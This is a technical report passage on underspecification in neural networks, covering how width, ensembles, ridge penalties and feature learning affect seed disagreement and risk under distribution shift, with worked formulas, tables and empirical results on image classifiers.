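Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that a harder shift never gives a lower risk if the total variance is the same as in training and the label noise is small (at most 0.363 for the rectifier). Many pairs of shifts can't be ranked, because each is worse in some directions. The activation function or N/n can then affect which of the two does more damage.

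### What width removes

The table lists the risks that the formulas give for the swapped variances, with ‖β‖ = 1 and a vanishing ridge penalty. It also lists S, the disagreement between two models trained on the same data with different seeds.

| N/n | Risk before the shift | Risk after | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 0.268 | 0.574 | 0.473 | 0.758 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.384 | 0.236 | 0.379 |
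| 10 | 0.045 | 0.215 | 0.026 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.196 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| kernel limit | 0.032 | 0.194 | 0 | 0 |

As the network gets wider, the shifted risk falls and the gap between the two risks narrows from 0.31 to 0.16. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that neither the shifted risk nor the gap can increase with N for N > n, under a vanishing penalty and a hard shift that keeps the total variance the same. They describe this as a robustness benefit of overparameterisation.

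Whether wider networks are more robust depends on whether you measure the absolute or the relative increase in risk, though. At N = 1.5n the shift roughly doubles the risk, while in the kernel limit it multiplies the risk by six. Width removes error that was present both before and after the shift, and the remaining error is much more sensitive to this shift. The absolute increase matters more to someone affected by the errors, but the ratio, which worsens with width, is the better measure of how misleading a held-out score can be.

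Above N = n, the shifted risk is an exact linear function of the unshifted risk as the width varies. The slope in this example is 1.60, so any reduction in unshifted risk comes with a reduction 1.6 times as large in shifted risk. The paper proves that the slope is at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones, again with equal total variance. Similarly, each percentage point of accuracy that image classifiers gained on the CIFAR-10 test set of small photographs tended to come with a gain of 1.7 points on a newly collected version.

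These guarantees assume a vanishing penalty, but practitioners usually tune the penalty. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) extends a theorem that Simon and colleagues proved in 2023 for single models. With the best penalty for each size, adding neurons or data always reduces the risk of random feature ridge regression on the training distribution.

Under a shift, however, the best penalty depends on which data you tune it on. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared two ways of tuning it for a rectifier network with strong label noise. When they tuned the penalty on the shifted distribution, the shifted risk never rose with width. Usually only the training distribution is available for tuning, and when they used that instead, the shifted risk rose and then fell with width for sufficiently hard shifts, with a peak that was no longer at N = n. The two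 choices agree in the kernel limit, where the best total penalty, including the built-in part, equals the noise variance whatever the shift. At moderate widths, though, adding neurons can increase the shifted risk even when the penalty is optimal on held-out data from the training distribution.

Later theory also supports the view that wider models do better under shift. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, by Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, reports that Hao and colleagues proved lower bounds in 2024 on how much extra capacity or averaging reduces the risk under specific shifts. These bounds hold at finite sizes, without taking the proportional limit.

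### A shift fixed in advance and a shift chosen afterwards

Width helps here, even though the mean shift that D'Amour and colleagues constructed nearly doubled the risk of a very wide network. The results differ because of when the shift was chosen.

A mean shift that moves every input by x₀ raises the risk by (e·x₀)², where e is the error in the network's learned coefficients. Adding variance Δ² along the direction of x₀ raises it by the same amount. If we choose that direction before training, the effect of the added variance disappears as d grows, because the covariance formulas average over all d directions and a change in one of them has weight 1/d. The effect of a random mean shift disappears too. D'Amour and colleagues choose x₀ after training, so its effect does not disappear.

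In the isotropic running example, all directions have the same variance during training, so no direction is harder to learn than another. A covariance shift chosen in advance therefore leaves the risk unchanged on average, as long as it keeps the total variance the same. But the same network is vulnerable to a single vector chosen with knowledge of its weights.

The two kinds of shift also affect seeds differently. The shifted risk under a fixed covariance change is again a sum over very many directions, so it should be nearly the same for every seed. At N = 2n in the table, the disagreement between the two networks rises from 0.236 to 0.379, but neither becomes better than the other. The constructed mean shift, by contrast, harms one network but not others that were equally good before the shift. A benchmark built from a broad change in the inputs could therefore show every seed degrading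 equally, even though a narrower change would make some degrade more than others.

### Can disagreement replace labels?

Labels for data from a new hospital or camera are expensive, but unlabelled inputs are often plentiful, and S requires no labels. Lee and colleagues ask when disagreement on the new inputs tracks error on those inputs. Their question came from experiments by Baek and colleagues on pairs of deep networks. In those experiments, agreement on shifted data was a linear function of agreement on fresh data from the training distribution, with the same slope and intercept as the corresponding line for accuracy.

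Their Theorem 4.1 proves part of this for random feature models. For N > n and a vanishing penalty,

S_shifted = a·S, with a = (ω + I*)/(ω + I)

when the total variance is unchanged. Here ω and I are the quantities from their formula for S, and I* is I with each direction weighted by its test variance instead of its training variance. None of the three depends on N, so all widths lie on one line through the origin. In the example, ω = 0.363, I = 0.118 and I* = 0.409, which gives a = 1.60.

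The risk follows a line with the same slope, but its intercept can be different. The reason follows from the relation S = 2(R − R̄), where R̄ is the risk of the average over infinitely many seeds. The relation holds on any test distribution with noise-free target values, so

R = R̄ + S/2 and R_shifted = R̄_shifted + a·S/2.

Eliminating S gives

R_shifted = a·R + (R̄_shifted − a·R̄).

The term in brackets is the intercept. It contains only the errors of the average predictor, and the disagreement between seeds gives no information about those errors. In the example, the intercept is 0.194 − 1.60 × 0.032 = 0.143.

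Disagreement therefore predicts changes in the shifted risk but not its level. Widening the network from 2n to 10n lowers the ordinary risk by 0.105, and multiplying this by the slope correctly predicts a drop of 0.168 on the shifted data. But assuming that risk and disagreement share the same line gives a predicted shifted risk of 0.072 at N = 10n, when the true value is 0.215. At N = 100n, the predictions from two seeds have a mean squared difference of only 0.004 on the shifted inputs, but each seed still has a risk of 0.196.

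Changing the training sample along with the seed would help only a little. Lee and colleagues prove that this independent disagreement also follows a line with slope a, but has its own intercept. In the example that intercept is 0.011, still far below 0.143, because most of the remaining error comes from shrinkage that affects every training sample alike.

The line has several limits:

- For N < n, the quantities in the slope change with the width, and the points no longer lie on a line.
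- Disagreement between networks that share hidden weights but not training data has no such line at any width, because it contains two terms that change with N in different ways.
- A positive ridge penalty makes the relation approximate. Lee and colleagues bound the deviation, which vanishes as the penalty goes to zero. For networks that share their training data, the bound also vanishes as N/d grows.

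They tested the theorem on real images by training rectifier random feature models, without a penalty, on n = 1,000 images of 3,072 numbers each. The width N ranged from 3,000 to 49,000. The theory predicts that S falls by a factor of 24 over this range, which is wide enough to show a departure from a straight line. The first test used two classes of CIFAR-10, with artificial fog or snow as the shift. The second used two groups of ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, and again added corruptions. The third used Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumour cells in a patch of tissue, and the shift was from one hospital's slides to another's.

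Disagreement stayed on a line in all three tests, although the inputs were not Gaussian and the labels were not linear functions of them. Lee and colleagues computed the predicted slope from the covariances of the images alone. The risk showed no clear linear trend, even though they fitted the intercept of its line to the data. This was especially so on Tiny ImageNet and on Camelyon17, whose hospital data are the closest of the three to a real deployment. They attribute this to an additional change in the relation between image and label, which affects the risk but cannot affect a comparison of two outputs. The theory therefore predicted disagreement, which can be measured without labels, but failed to predict the risk, which someone without labels would rely on it to estimate.

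### Averaging many networks

The other way to remove seed variation is to average the outputs of many networks trained on the same data with different seeds. D'Amour and colleagues calculated that, in the proportional limit with N > n, the average over infinitely many seeds equals the kernel predictor. Dern and colleagues study the same equality at finite sizes.

Consider the features of a new input x. Across random neurons, the feature at x is correlated with the same neuron's features at the n training inputs. We can therefore split it into the best linear prediction from those n values and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. The network fits the training labels exactly, so the predictable part contributes exactly

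K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y,

the output of the infinitely wide network, whatever the seed. Only the remainder makes the prediction depend on the draw of W. If the features are jointly Gaussian, the remainder is independent of the training features and averages to zero. An infinite ensemble then equals a single infinitely wide network at every input, including shifted ones.

The argument holds only with at least as many neurons as examples (N ≥ n) and no penalty, since otherwise the network would not fit the labels exactly. With fewer neurons than examples, averaging does not remove the extra ridge penalty caused by finite width.

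Dern and colleagues state the exact equality for a much wider class of features, in which the remainder may depend on the training features. That is too strong, as an example with one training input shows. The input has label 1, and each neuron's feature there is 1 or 2 with equal probability. At a new input, the feature is 1 for neurons whose training feature is 1, and 0 for the others. The infinitely wide network outputs 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 at the new input. A network with two neurons outputs 1, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, so an infinite ensemble of such networks outputs 0.35. With ten neurons per network the ensemble outputs about 0.22, and with a hundred it outputs 0.202.

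The equality is therefore only approximate for features like these, but the error shrinks quickly with width. The paper's experiments fit this. The average of 10,000 ReLU networks with 200 neurons each, all trained on the same six examples, was visually indistinguishable from the infinitely wide network. On housing data, large ensembles were close to the infinitely wide model when N was above n, but not when it was below. The paper also proves that adding a ridge penalty changes the difference by at most an amount proportional to the penalty.

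If the average network is the infinitely wide one, the variance between ensemble members at x is the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide network. This variance measures how far the prediction would move if we added neurons, but people who use it as a measure of uncertainty usually want to know how far the prediction would move if we collected more data instead.

For Gaussian features the two are at least related. The variance between members is then

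q(x)·‖h‖²/(N − n − 1),

where q(x) is the Bayesian posterior variance at x for a prior with covariance K, and ‖h‖² = yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y measures the size of the fitted function. The spread ranks inputs in the same order as the posterior does, but its scale is arbitrary. Doubling all the labels quadruples it and adding neurons shrinks it towards zero, while neither changes q(x). For rectifier features even the ranking can fail. With six examples and 200 neurons, Dern and colleagues found that the spread and the posterior variance had substantially different shapes across the input range.

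This interpretation covers only the spread that comes from random features, not the part that random initial functions add in the neural tangent regime.

### One large network or several small ones?

An ensemble of M networks with N neurons each uses as many neurons as a single network of width MN. Averaging M independent seeds divides the seed's part of the risk, S/2, by M. In the isotropic running example, with n = 3d and no label noise or penalty, the ensemble's risk for N > n is therefore

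0.028 + 0.145/(M(N/n − 1)).

A single network of width MN has MN/n − 1 in the denominator, which is larger than MN/n − M, so it always does better. For a total of 10n neurons, the risks are:

| Networks | Neurons in each | Risk of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10n | 0.044 |
| 2 | 5n | 0.046 |
| 5 | 2n | 0.057 |
| 8 | 1.25n | 0.100 |
| 10 | n | infinite |
| 20 | n/2 | 0.14 |

Splitting one wide model into several networks and averaging them increases error only slightly, as long as each network's number of features N stays well above the number of training samples n. The higher error near N = n comes from the double-descent peak, which averaging a few networks cannot remove.

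Ruben and colleagues remove the peak by choosing the best ridge penalty for each arrangement. They prove that, for a fixed total number of neurons, the risk then increases with the number of networks, so a single large network is always best. When the penalty keeps the average predictor's error constant, widening a network reduces variance faster than adding another network does. The proof starts from an error formula that treats the features as Gaussian. Others have justified it rigorously for single networks, but not yet for ensembles.

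An experiment on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 divided 1,024 random features among different numbers of networks. Splitting always raised the best achievable error, but the increase was noticeable only when each network had about as many features as training examples, or fewer. However, ensembles came close to their own best error over a wider range of penalties. That could be useful under shift, where the right penalty is unknown, but the experiment did not test shifted data.

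When networks have far fewer neurons than training examples, it matters more whether neurons are used to widen the networks or to add new ones. Ruben and colleagues derive power laws for how the error falls as the total number of neurons grows, and estimate the exponents for two image tasks. Using ten times as many neurons, with all the new ones going into wider networks, reduces the error that width can remove by about 21% on CIFAR-10 and 61% on handwritten digits. If the neurons go into additional networks of the same size instead, the predicted exponent is zero, because even an average of infinitely many small networks would still have some error.

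The comparison carries over to fixed covariance shifts when there is no penalty, because averaging M networks divides the variance due to the seed by M on any test inputs. For the swapped variances, one network with 10n neurons has a shifted risk of 0.215, and the average of five networks with 2n neurons each has a shifted risk of 0.232. Both are close to the kernel limit of 0.194, which no number of networks can improve on.

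Dern and colleagues found a similar pattern in fully trained networks on the housing data. Ensembles of three-layer networks, each with 256 neurons per layer, had about the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. Ruben and colleagues mention deep ensembles in which larger models did not always do better. They argue that any such exception must come from feature learning, which random feature models lack, since lazily trained networks reduce to kernel methods.

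### A spurious cue that every seed uses

Both remedies lead to the same average predictor, so neither helps if that predictor relies on the wrong cue, such as the correlated background that Bombari and Mondelli studied. They also give a formula for the effective penalty behind this reliance. If the training error is an average over examples and the explicit penalty is λ, the equivalent linear regression has penalty

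(μ*²/μ₁²)·(d/n) + λd/(μ₁²N).

The second term disappears as N grows, but the first does not depend on N. The equivalence also holds on inputs from a shifted distribution. The theorem assumes an odd activation function and a width that grows somewhat faster than n.

The formula suggests two ways to reduce the reliance on the background. The first is more data, which makes d/n smaller. Suppose half the input coordinates are core features and half are background features, all with variance 1, and each background coordinate has correlation 0.5 with one core coordinate. The Gaussian formulas from Tripuraneni and colleagues, which also cover the rectifier, imply that for n = 3d the average network gives a core feature 0.82 of its correct weight and moves 0.075 to the background. For n = 10d, these numbers are 0.95 and 0.024. They are the same at every width above n, so adding neurons beyond that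 point does not reduce the reliance on the background.

Removing the correlation at test time is a hard shift in the sense defined above, because it moves variance into directions where core and background differ, and the training data varied little in those directions. With n = 3d, it raises the average predictor's error from 0.023 to 0.036. Before the shift, the weight on the background partly made up for the missing weight on the core feature, so it lowered error on held-out data from the training distribution.

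The second is a more nearly linear activation function. Bombari and Mondelli compared tanh, for which μ*²/μ₁² is about 0.1, with a function for which it is about 0.01. Without any explicit penalty, the tanh model's predictions still followed the original label after the input's core feature was replaced. This dependence was close to zero for the nearly linear function.

Models also pick up a background more easily when it varies mainly along a few strong directions, like a uniformly blue one. Bombari and Mondelli evened out the variance of the backgrounds in pictures of boats and trucks before training, and the models relied on them less. The models' error on ordinary test pictures went up, because the background there still helps to tell a boat from a truck.

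## What does a model with fixed features leave out?

The calculations so far used a linear target, β·x, partly because a random feature model can learn only linear functions in the proportional limit. Its neurons cannot adapt to the target, so it needs enormous amounts of data to learn anything more complicated, even a function that a single well-chosen neuron could represent. Networks that train their features can learn some of these targets from far fewer examples, but they may also differ from one another in which features they form.

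### The nonlinear part of the target acts as noise

A random nonlinear part of the target acts like additional noise. In Mei and Montanari's formula, its variance F² adds to the variance τ² of the label noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio is ‖β‖²/(F² + τ²). Since the model never learns this part, F² also adds to the risk at every width.

Suppose the target is a single rectifier neuron, max(0, w*·x), with w* of length 1. The linear part contributes 0.25 of its 0.341 variance, and the nonlinear remainder contributes 0.091. If this remainder acts like Mei and Montanari's random function, the earlier formulas for n = 3d and N = 2n give a risk R of about 0.25 and a disagreement S of about 0.25. The ratio S/R is about 1.0, compared with 1.68 for the linear target. In the kernel limit, S is zero and the risk is 0.127, mostly from the remainder. Models trained from different seeds all miss the same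 nonlinear function, so they share more of their error than they did with a linear target.

### Each degree costs a factor of d

With more data and neurons, the model can learn more than linear functions, but only one polynomial degree at a time. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If the number of samples n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), where d is the input dimension, an infinitely wide random feature model learns only the best polynomial approximation of degree k. The same holds for the number of neurons N if the data are unlimited. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, give the result for finite N and n. The risk is then the larger of the two limiting risks, so the smaller of N and n determines the degree.

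For d = 100, cubic functions therefore need on the order of a million examples and a million neurons. (The theorem gives the power of d, not the constant. There are 171,700 different cubic monomials in 100 variables.) The table shows what this means for the single rectifier neuron, when the learner is infinitely wide and its activation function contains every degree:

| Training examples, d = 100 | Highest degree learned | Remaining risk | Share of the target's variance |
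|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | 1 | 0.091 | 27% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | 2 | 0.011 | 3.3% |
| 1 million to 100 million | 3 | 0.011 | 3.3% |
| 100 million to 10 billion | 4 | 0.005 | 1.4% |

The values apply well inside each range. The third row brings no improvement because a rectifier has no cubic part.

The barrier arises because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so the kernel treats all directions alike. There are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k, and the kernel spreads a fixed amount of weight evenly over them. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that the corresponding eigenvalues of the n × n kernel matrix are of order n/d^k, while the higher-degree parts of the activation function act as a ridge penalty of order 1. This penalty suppresses components with much smaller eigenvalues. With d = 100 and n = 10,000, the eigenvalues are roughly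 100 for linear functions, 1 for quadratic ones and 0.01 for cubic ones. The model therefore learns nearly all of the linear part, perhaps half of the quadratic part and about 1% of the cubic part.

Training the hidden weights in the neural tangent regime does not remove the barrier. A network with N neurons has about Nd trained weights, so it needs fewer neurons to fit a polynomial of a given degree, but it needs as many examples as before. Ghorbani and colleagues' bound on the number of examples, n, covers fully connected networks of any depth that stay in this regime and start from independent Gaussian weights. Such networks cannot beat a constant prediction on the target x₁³ − 3x₁ until n is close to d³.

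Ghorbani and colleagues simulated a random feature model on a simple quadratic function in dimensions from 20 to 100, and it failed to beat a constant prediction. In another simulation, the neural tangent model failed on a sum of cubic terms, one for each coordinate. The researchers then pointed each neuron's weight vector along a single coordinate axis, gave it a random length, and trained only the output weights. The error on the cubic target fell well below that of a constant prediction. The hidden weights were still random and fixed, but the researchers had used their knowledge of the target to choose the distribution.

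Real inputs are not uniform on a sphere. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if inputs lie close to a subspace of much lower dimension, that dimension may replace d. The theorem also does not cover kernels that treat some directions differently from others, such as those of convolutional networks.

### Rare features that fit perfectly

A very wide random layer may happen to contain a few neurons that already compute the right answer, but a toy model suggests that training does not find them and rely on them.

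Suppose that labels are +1 or −1, that a fraction p of the features match the label on every input, and that the rest are independent coin flips. The minimum-norm rule gives each feature a weight proportional to its inner product with the n training labels, which is n for a perfect feature and typically about √n in magnitude for a random one. A feature's contribution to fitting the labels is proportional to the square of this inner product, so the perfect features contribute pn² in total and the random ones (1 − p)n. The perfect features supply more than half of the fit only if n is greater than about 1/p. If a useful circuit takes C bits to specify and therefore has a frequency of 2^(−C), this requires about 2^C examples, or about a million for C = 20.

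In kernel terms, the label direction has eigenvalue pn, and the random features act as a ridge penalty of 1 − p. The polynomial barrier depends on the same comparison between eigenvalue and ridge, with 1/d^k in place of p. However, the conclusion that wide networks barely use rare useful features depends on several assumptions.

Features that contribute little to a network's output can still be enough to classify inputs correctly. At a new input, the coin-flip features average to zero in an infinitely wide network, so the output is the correct label multiplied by pn/(pn + 1 − p). With p = 10⁻⁶ and n = 1,000, this factor is about 0.001. The squared error is then almost as bad as for a constant output of zero, but a classifier that uses only the sign is always right. At finite width, the coin-flip features add noise of size √(n/N), which exceeds the signal unless N is above about a billion.

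Real features can also be partly informative, unlike those in the toy model, which are either perfect or coin flips. In the rectifier example with d = 100, fewer than one in 10³⁵ random neurons point within about 26 degrees of w*. A random feature model still learns the linear part of the target, 73% of the variance, from a modest multiple of d examples by combining many neurons that each correlate slightly with the target. The toy model would suggest that the network needs an impossible amount of data, and that conclusion better fits the remaining, nonlinear part.

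The result also depends on choosing the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. If training instead minimised the sum of the absolute weights, it would use only the perfect features at any n. An exact fit with perfect features has a total absolute weight of 1, and any fit that uses features with weaker correlations needs more. Finally, the argument assumes fixed features, as in the neural tangent regime, and may not hold if neurons can move towards a useful direction.

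### What one gradient step changes

Misiakiewicz and Montanari report that a network with one trained neuron can learn the earlier single-neuron target, σ(w*·x), by gradient descent from about d log d examples if σ is smooth, bounded and strictly increasing. For d = 100, this is about 460 examples, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Random feature and neural tangent models cannot learn the same target exactly if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of d.

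Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, work out how much of this advantage a wide network gains from one gradient step on the hidden weights when N, n and d grow in proportion. They start with small output weights, take the step, and then fit the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

Before the step, the network's output is close to zero, so the training error at each example is simply its label. The slope of σ averages to μ₁. The gradient therefore moves neuron j by approximately

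(η/√N)·μ₁·g_j·v, with v = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i,

where η is the step size and g_j is a standard Gaussian number from the initial output weight. All neurons move along the same line, at different speeds and in either direction. The vector v measures how the labels correlate with each input coordinate, so with enough data it points along the linear part of the target. It contains no hidden weights. Every seed trained on the same data therefore moves its neurons along the same direction in the first step.

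With a constant η, each neuron moves by only about 1/√N, but the neurons' common movement can still change the largest singular value of the weight matrix. For example, with N = 2d and unlimited data, if the common movement has twice the typical scale of the initial weights (θ = 2), the squared overlap between the weight matrix's leading direction and the target's direction is 0.70 after the step. Ba and colleagues prove that, for odd activation functions, such a step lowers the risk whenever σ and the target both have a linear part. But the model still learns only linear functions, and the improvement vanishes as N/n tends to infinity.

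A step of size √N has a different effect because it moves each neuron's weight vector by an amount comparable to the vector's initial length. When σ = erf, a smooth S-shaped function, and the target is erf(w*·x), a model with fixed random features cannot reduce its risk below 0.040 in the proportional limit. Ba and colleagues prove that after one large step, the risk is at most a constant times d/n when n/d is large enough. The proof uses neurons that have moved a suitable distance along w*. The rest of each neuron's weights are random and act as Gaussian noise. Averaging erf over this noise only stretches it by a factor of √3, so neurons that have moved √3 units along w* average to exactly the target.

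This works for only some pairs of activation function and target. If the target is x₁³ − 3x₁, its correlation with every input coordinate is zero, so v contains only sampling noise and the first step doesn't reveal the relevant direction. Ba and colleagues note that gradient descent may need a long search to find that direction for some targets, so a target that is hard for fixed features can also be hard for trained ones. For the risk after a large step, they prove only an upper bound. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) studies the same problem.

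### An infinitely wide network that still learns features

It may seem odd that one trained neuron can learn what an infinitely wide network cannot. Misiakiewicz and Montanari trace this to the factor 1/√N in front of the sum over neurons, which leads to the neural tangent regime. With 1/N instead, and learning rates raised to match, the neurons keep moving by a noticeable amount however many there are. The name for this choice is the mean-field scaling:

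f(x) = (1/N) Σ_j a_j σ(w_j·x).

The output is now an average over neurons, so it depends only on how their weights (a_j, w_j) are distributed. Each neuron's gradient depends on its own weights and the network's output, and so on the same distribution. If the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, then by the law of large numbers the starting distribution approaches the same limit for every seed as N grows. From there, the distribution evolves according to a deterministic differential equation.

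Two infinitely wide networks trained from different seeds therefore compute the same function, even though their features have changed. The random initial function, which caused disagreement in the neural tangent regime, does not cause it here because the average over neurons at the start also converges to a fixed function. Agreement between seeds comes from averaging over many neurons, so it does not show that a network has kept its initial features.

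Misiakiewicz and Montanari state the result for two-layer networks with small gradient steps, under further technical assumptions. N must grow while the data distribution, the dimension and the training time stay fixed, so the result does not cover the proportional limit. Yang and Hu's maximal update parameterisation extends this kind of scaling to deeper networks. Ba and colleagues' large step follows the same scaling, in which a neuron's response to an input changes by about as much as the initial size of that response.

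### Which features does training form?

In a finite network, small differences between initial weights need not average out, and training can amplify them. The two-weight example from the start of this report can show this with a small change. There is again one training example, (1, 1) with label 2. But each input now passes through its own chain of three weights, so its coefficient is their product. If the weights in each chain start out equal, the predictor is

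f(x) = u³x₁ + v³x₂.

Under gradient descent with tiny steps, u grows in proportion to u² and v in proportion to v², so the stronger chain pulls ahead. The difference 1/u − 1/v stays constant, which determines where training ends:

| Start (u, v) | Training | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.10, 0.11) | tangent approximation | 0.81 | 1.19 | −0.38 |
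| (0.10, 0.11) | full | 0.19 | 1.81 | −1.61 |
| (0.11, 0.10) | full | 1.81 | 0.19 | 1.61 |

All three predictors are exact on multiples of (1, 1). A 10% difference in the starting weights becomes a ninefold difference in the final coefficients, and swapping the starting values reverses which input the network relies on. The tangent approximation also favours the stronger chain, but only in the proportion set by the initial weights.

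Deep networks may be underspecified in the same way, with the seed determining which of several adequate internal features they form. A fixed-feature model can represent different random features, but not a process in which one feature grows at the expense of another. The example proves only that this can happen, and experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how often it does. Different internal features matter for underspecification only if they lead to different predictions on some inputs. In the mean-field limit, for example, individual neurons differ between seeds but the functions agree.

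The infinite-width limit also leaves out this kind of choice. Suppose that swapping x₁ and x₂ changes neither the data distribution nor the distribution of the initial weights. The differential equation then preserves the symmetry, so an infinitely wide network has to use both inputs equally. A finite network starts with a small imbalance and may end up relying mostly on one of them. The infinite-width result holds for a fixed training time, so it doesn't establish how wide a network must be to prevent this over long training.

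### Preferring one of two equally predictive cues

A fixed-feature model can still prefer one cue to another, but its preference comes from the kernel. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) study two cues that differ in predictivity (how often a cue gives the right label) and availability (how easily a network can extract it). They make a cue more available by multiplying it by a larger factor *a* in the input.

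One study found that small artificial networks preferred the more available of two cues that were each right 90% of the time. To explain this, the researchers analyzed the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network. They rescaled each cue slightly and calculated how much this changed the shape of the prediction, measured by its alignment with the original prediction. In a linear network, two equally predictive cues have equal effects, but in a rectifier network the more available one always has the larger effect. Even a less predictive cue can outweigh a more predictive one if its scale is large enough. By their formula, a cue that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time once its scale is more than about 1.24 times as large.

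The theorem assumes that the examples in each class lie very close together, and it replaces the rectifier's kernel with a quadratic approximation. That kernel is the random feature kernel, which omits the tangent kernel's second part because the network trains only its output weights. The two cues also have equal effects up to the eighth derivative. When one cue is twice as large as the other, their ninth derivatives differ by about 2.2, which a Taylor series divides by 362,880. The theorem gives the direction of the preference, but the leading term is far too small to account for the strong preferences in the experiments.

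Under these assumptions the kernel of a linear network has only one eigenfunction, so rescaling a cue only multiplies the whole prediction by a constant. A linear model can still rely more on one cue than the other. If we triple x₁ in the two-weight example, the training input becomes (3, 1) and the minimum-norm weights are (0.6, 0.2), so the first cue supplies 1.8 of the output of 2. With many examples in which the cues vary separately, an unpenalised linear fit no longer depends on their scale. That may be why Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models trained on 3,200 examples.

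Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that real data clusters are too spread out for such a small-variance assumption. They show that linear networks can prefer a cue simply because more of the training examples contain it. Suppose the data form clusters with centres at right angles to each other. For a cluster that contains a share π of the data and has its centre at distance 1 from the origin, the best linear predictor has a coefficient of size π/(s + π) along that centre, where s is the average variance within clusters. With s = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.82 for a cluster with 45% of the data and 0.33 for one with 5%. With s = 0.001, both coefficients are at least 0.98.

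The larger cluster's direction also has a larger eigenvalue, so gradient descent learns it faster. With these shares and s = 0.1, the network has learned only 47% of the smaller cluster's component by the time it has learned 90% of the larger one's. Stopping early therefore strengthens the preference, which remains even when training runs to the end. Lim and colleagues point out that their formula describes the best linear predictor for the training distribution, so it does not depend on the neural tangent approximation. This makes the preference a structural failure within linear models.

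But when both cues are perfectly predictive, as in the example with input (3, 1), a predictor that relied on the less available cue would have the same in-distribution risk. The preference for the more available cue is therefore arbitrary. It depends on the scale of the inputs and, as with the choice of kernel, is the same for every seed.

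## Do finite deep networks behave this way?

The theory makes three predictions about ordinary deep networks. Networks that differ only in their seed should have nearly the same in-distribution risk, they should behave differently under some distribution shifts, and the differences should shrink as the networks get wider relative to their training data. The first two predictions hold well for image classifiers. Greater width also reduces the differences, but the width a network needs depends on its task, and language models with billions of weights still differ noticeably between seeds.

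The largest tests of the first two predictions date from 2020 to 2023, which is old for this field. They used networks that are small by today's standards.

### Equal accuracy across seeds

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On held-out photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that starts from weights pretrained on 300 million other images. Those copies averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points.

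Even this small spread comes mostly from the finite test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings. Their accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. But a run's advantage on some images barely carried over to others. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

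To estimate the real differences in accuracy, suppose that a fraction ε_i of the runs misclassifies test image i, and that errors on different images are independent across runs. With m test images, the variance of the test accuracy is then

(1/m²) Σ_i ε_i(1 − ε_i).

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Only the excess variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.03 points, reflects differences that would persist on new images from the same distribution. Jordan found a similar value for 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet.

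The random feature model also predicts nearly equal risks across seeds, but with errors on different inputs, so this result doesn't show that the seed is irrelevant. In Jordan's experiment, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, 60.7% classified another correctly, and 21.8% got both right, close to the 22.0% expected if the two events were independent.

Jordan connects this pattern to a calibration property that Jiang and colleagues described in 2021. Of the images that a fraction q of runs assigns to a class, about a fraction q belong to it. In a two-class problem with outputs 0 and 1, two runs disagree on such an image with probability 2q(1 − q). If calibration holds, a single run is wrong with the same probability. S/R is then 1, half its maximum, and averaging the outputs of many runs would halve the squared error.

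The ImageNet networks agreed somewhat more than that. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 16% of the images, about two thirds of their error rate of 24%. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 6.4%, about half their error rate of 13.8%. The BiT copies started from the same pretrained weights, which may be why they shared more of their errors.

Equal accuracy also depends on training being stable and long enough. After 4 passes through CIFAR-10 instead of 64, the real standard deviation was 0.52 points. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT, training them further to recognise paraphrases. Over 1,000 runs each, the real standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning was known to be unstable.

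Networks with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual cases. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on five kinds of medical images with four network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random initial weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks had accuracy that was not statistically distinguishable from that of the best network in their group. Yet the share of test cases on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound.

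Requiring all 50 networks to agree is a strict standard, since a single disagreement makes a case count as unstable. The accuracies were also less similar than the tests suggest. In one ultrasound group they differed by up to 16 points, but the test set was too small to show that the difference was real.

### Larger differences under shift

D'Amour and colleagues then tested their ImageNet networks on altered images. The table lists four artificial corruptions at their highest intensity, followed by ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Standard deviations are in percentage points.

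| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | Standard deviation | BiT accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
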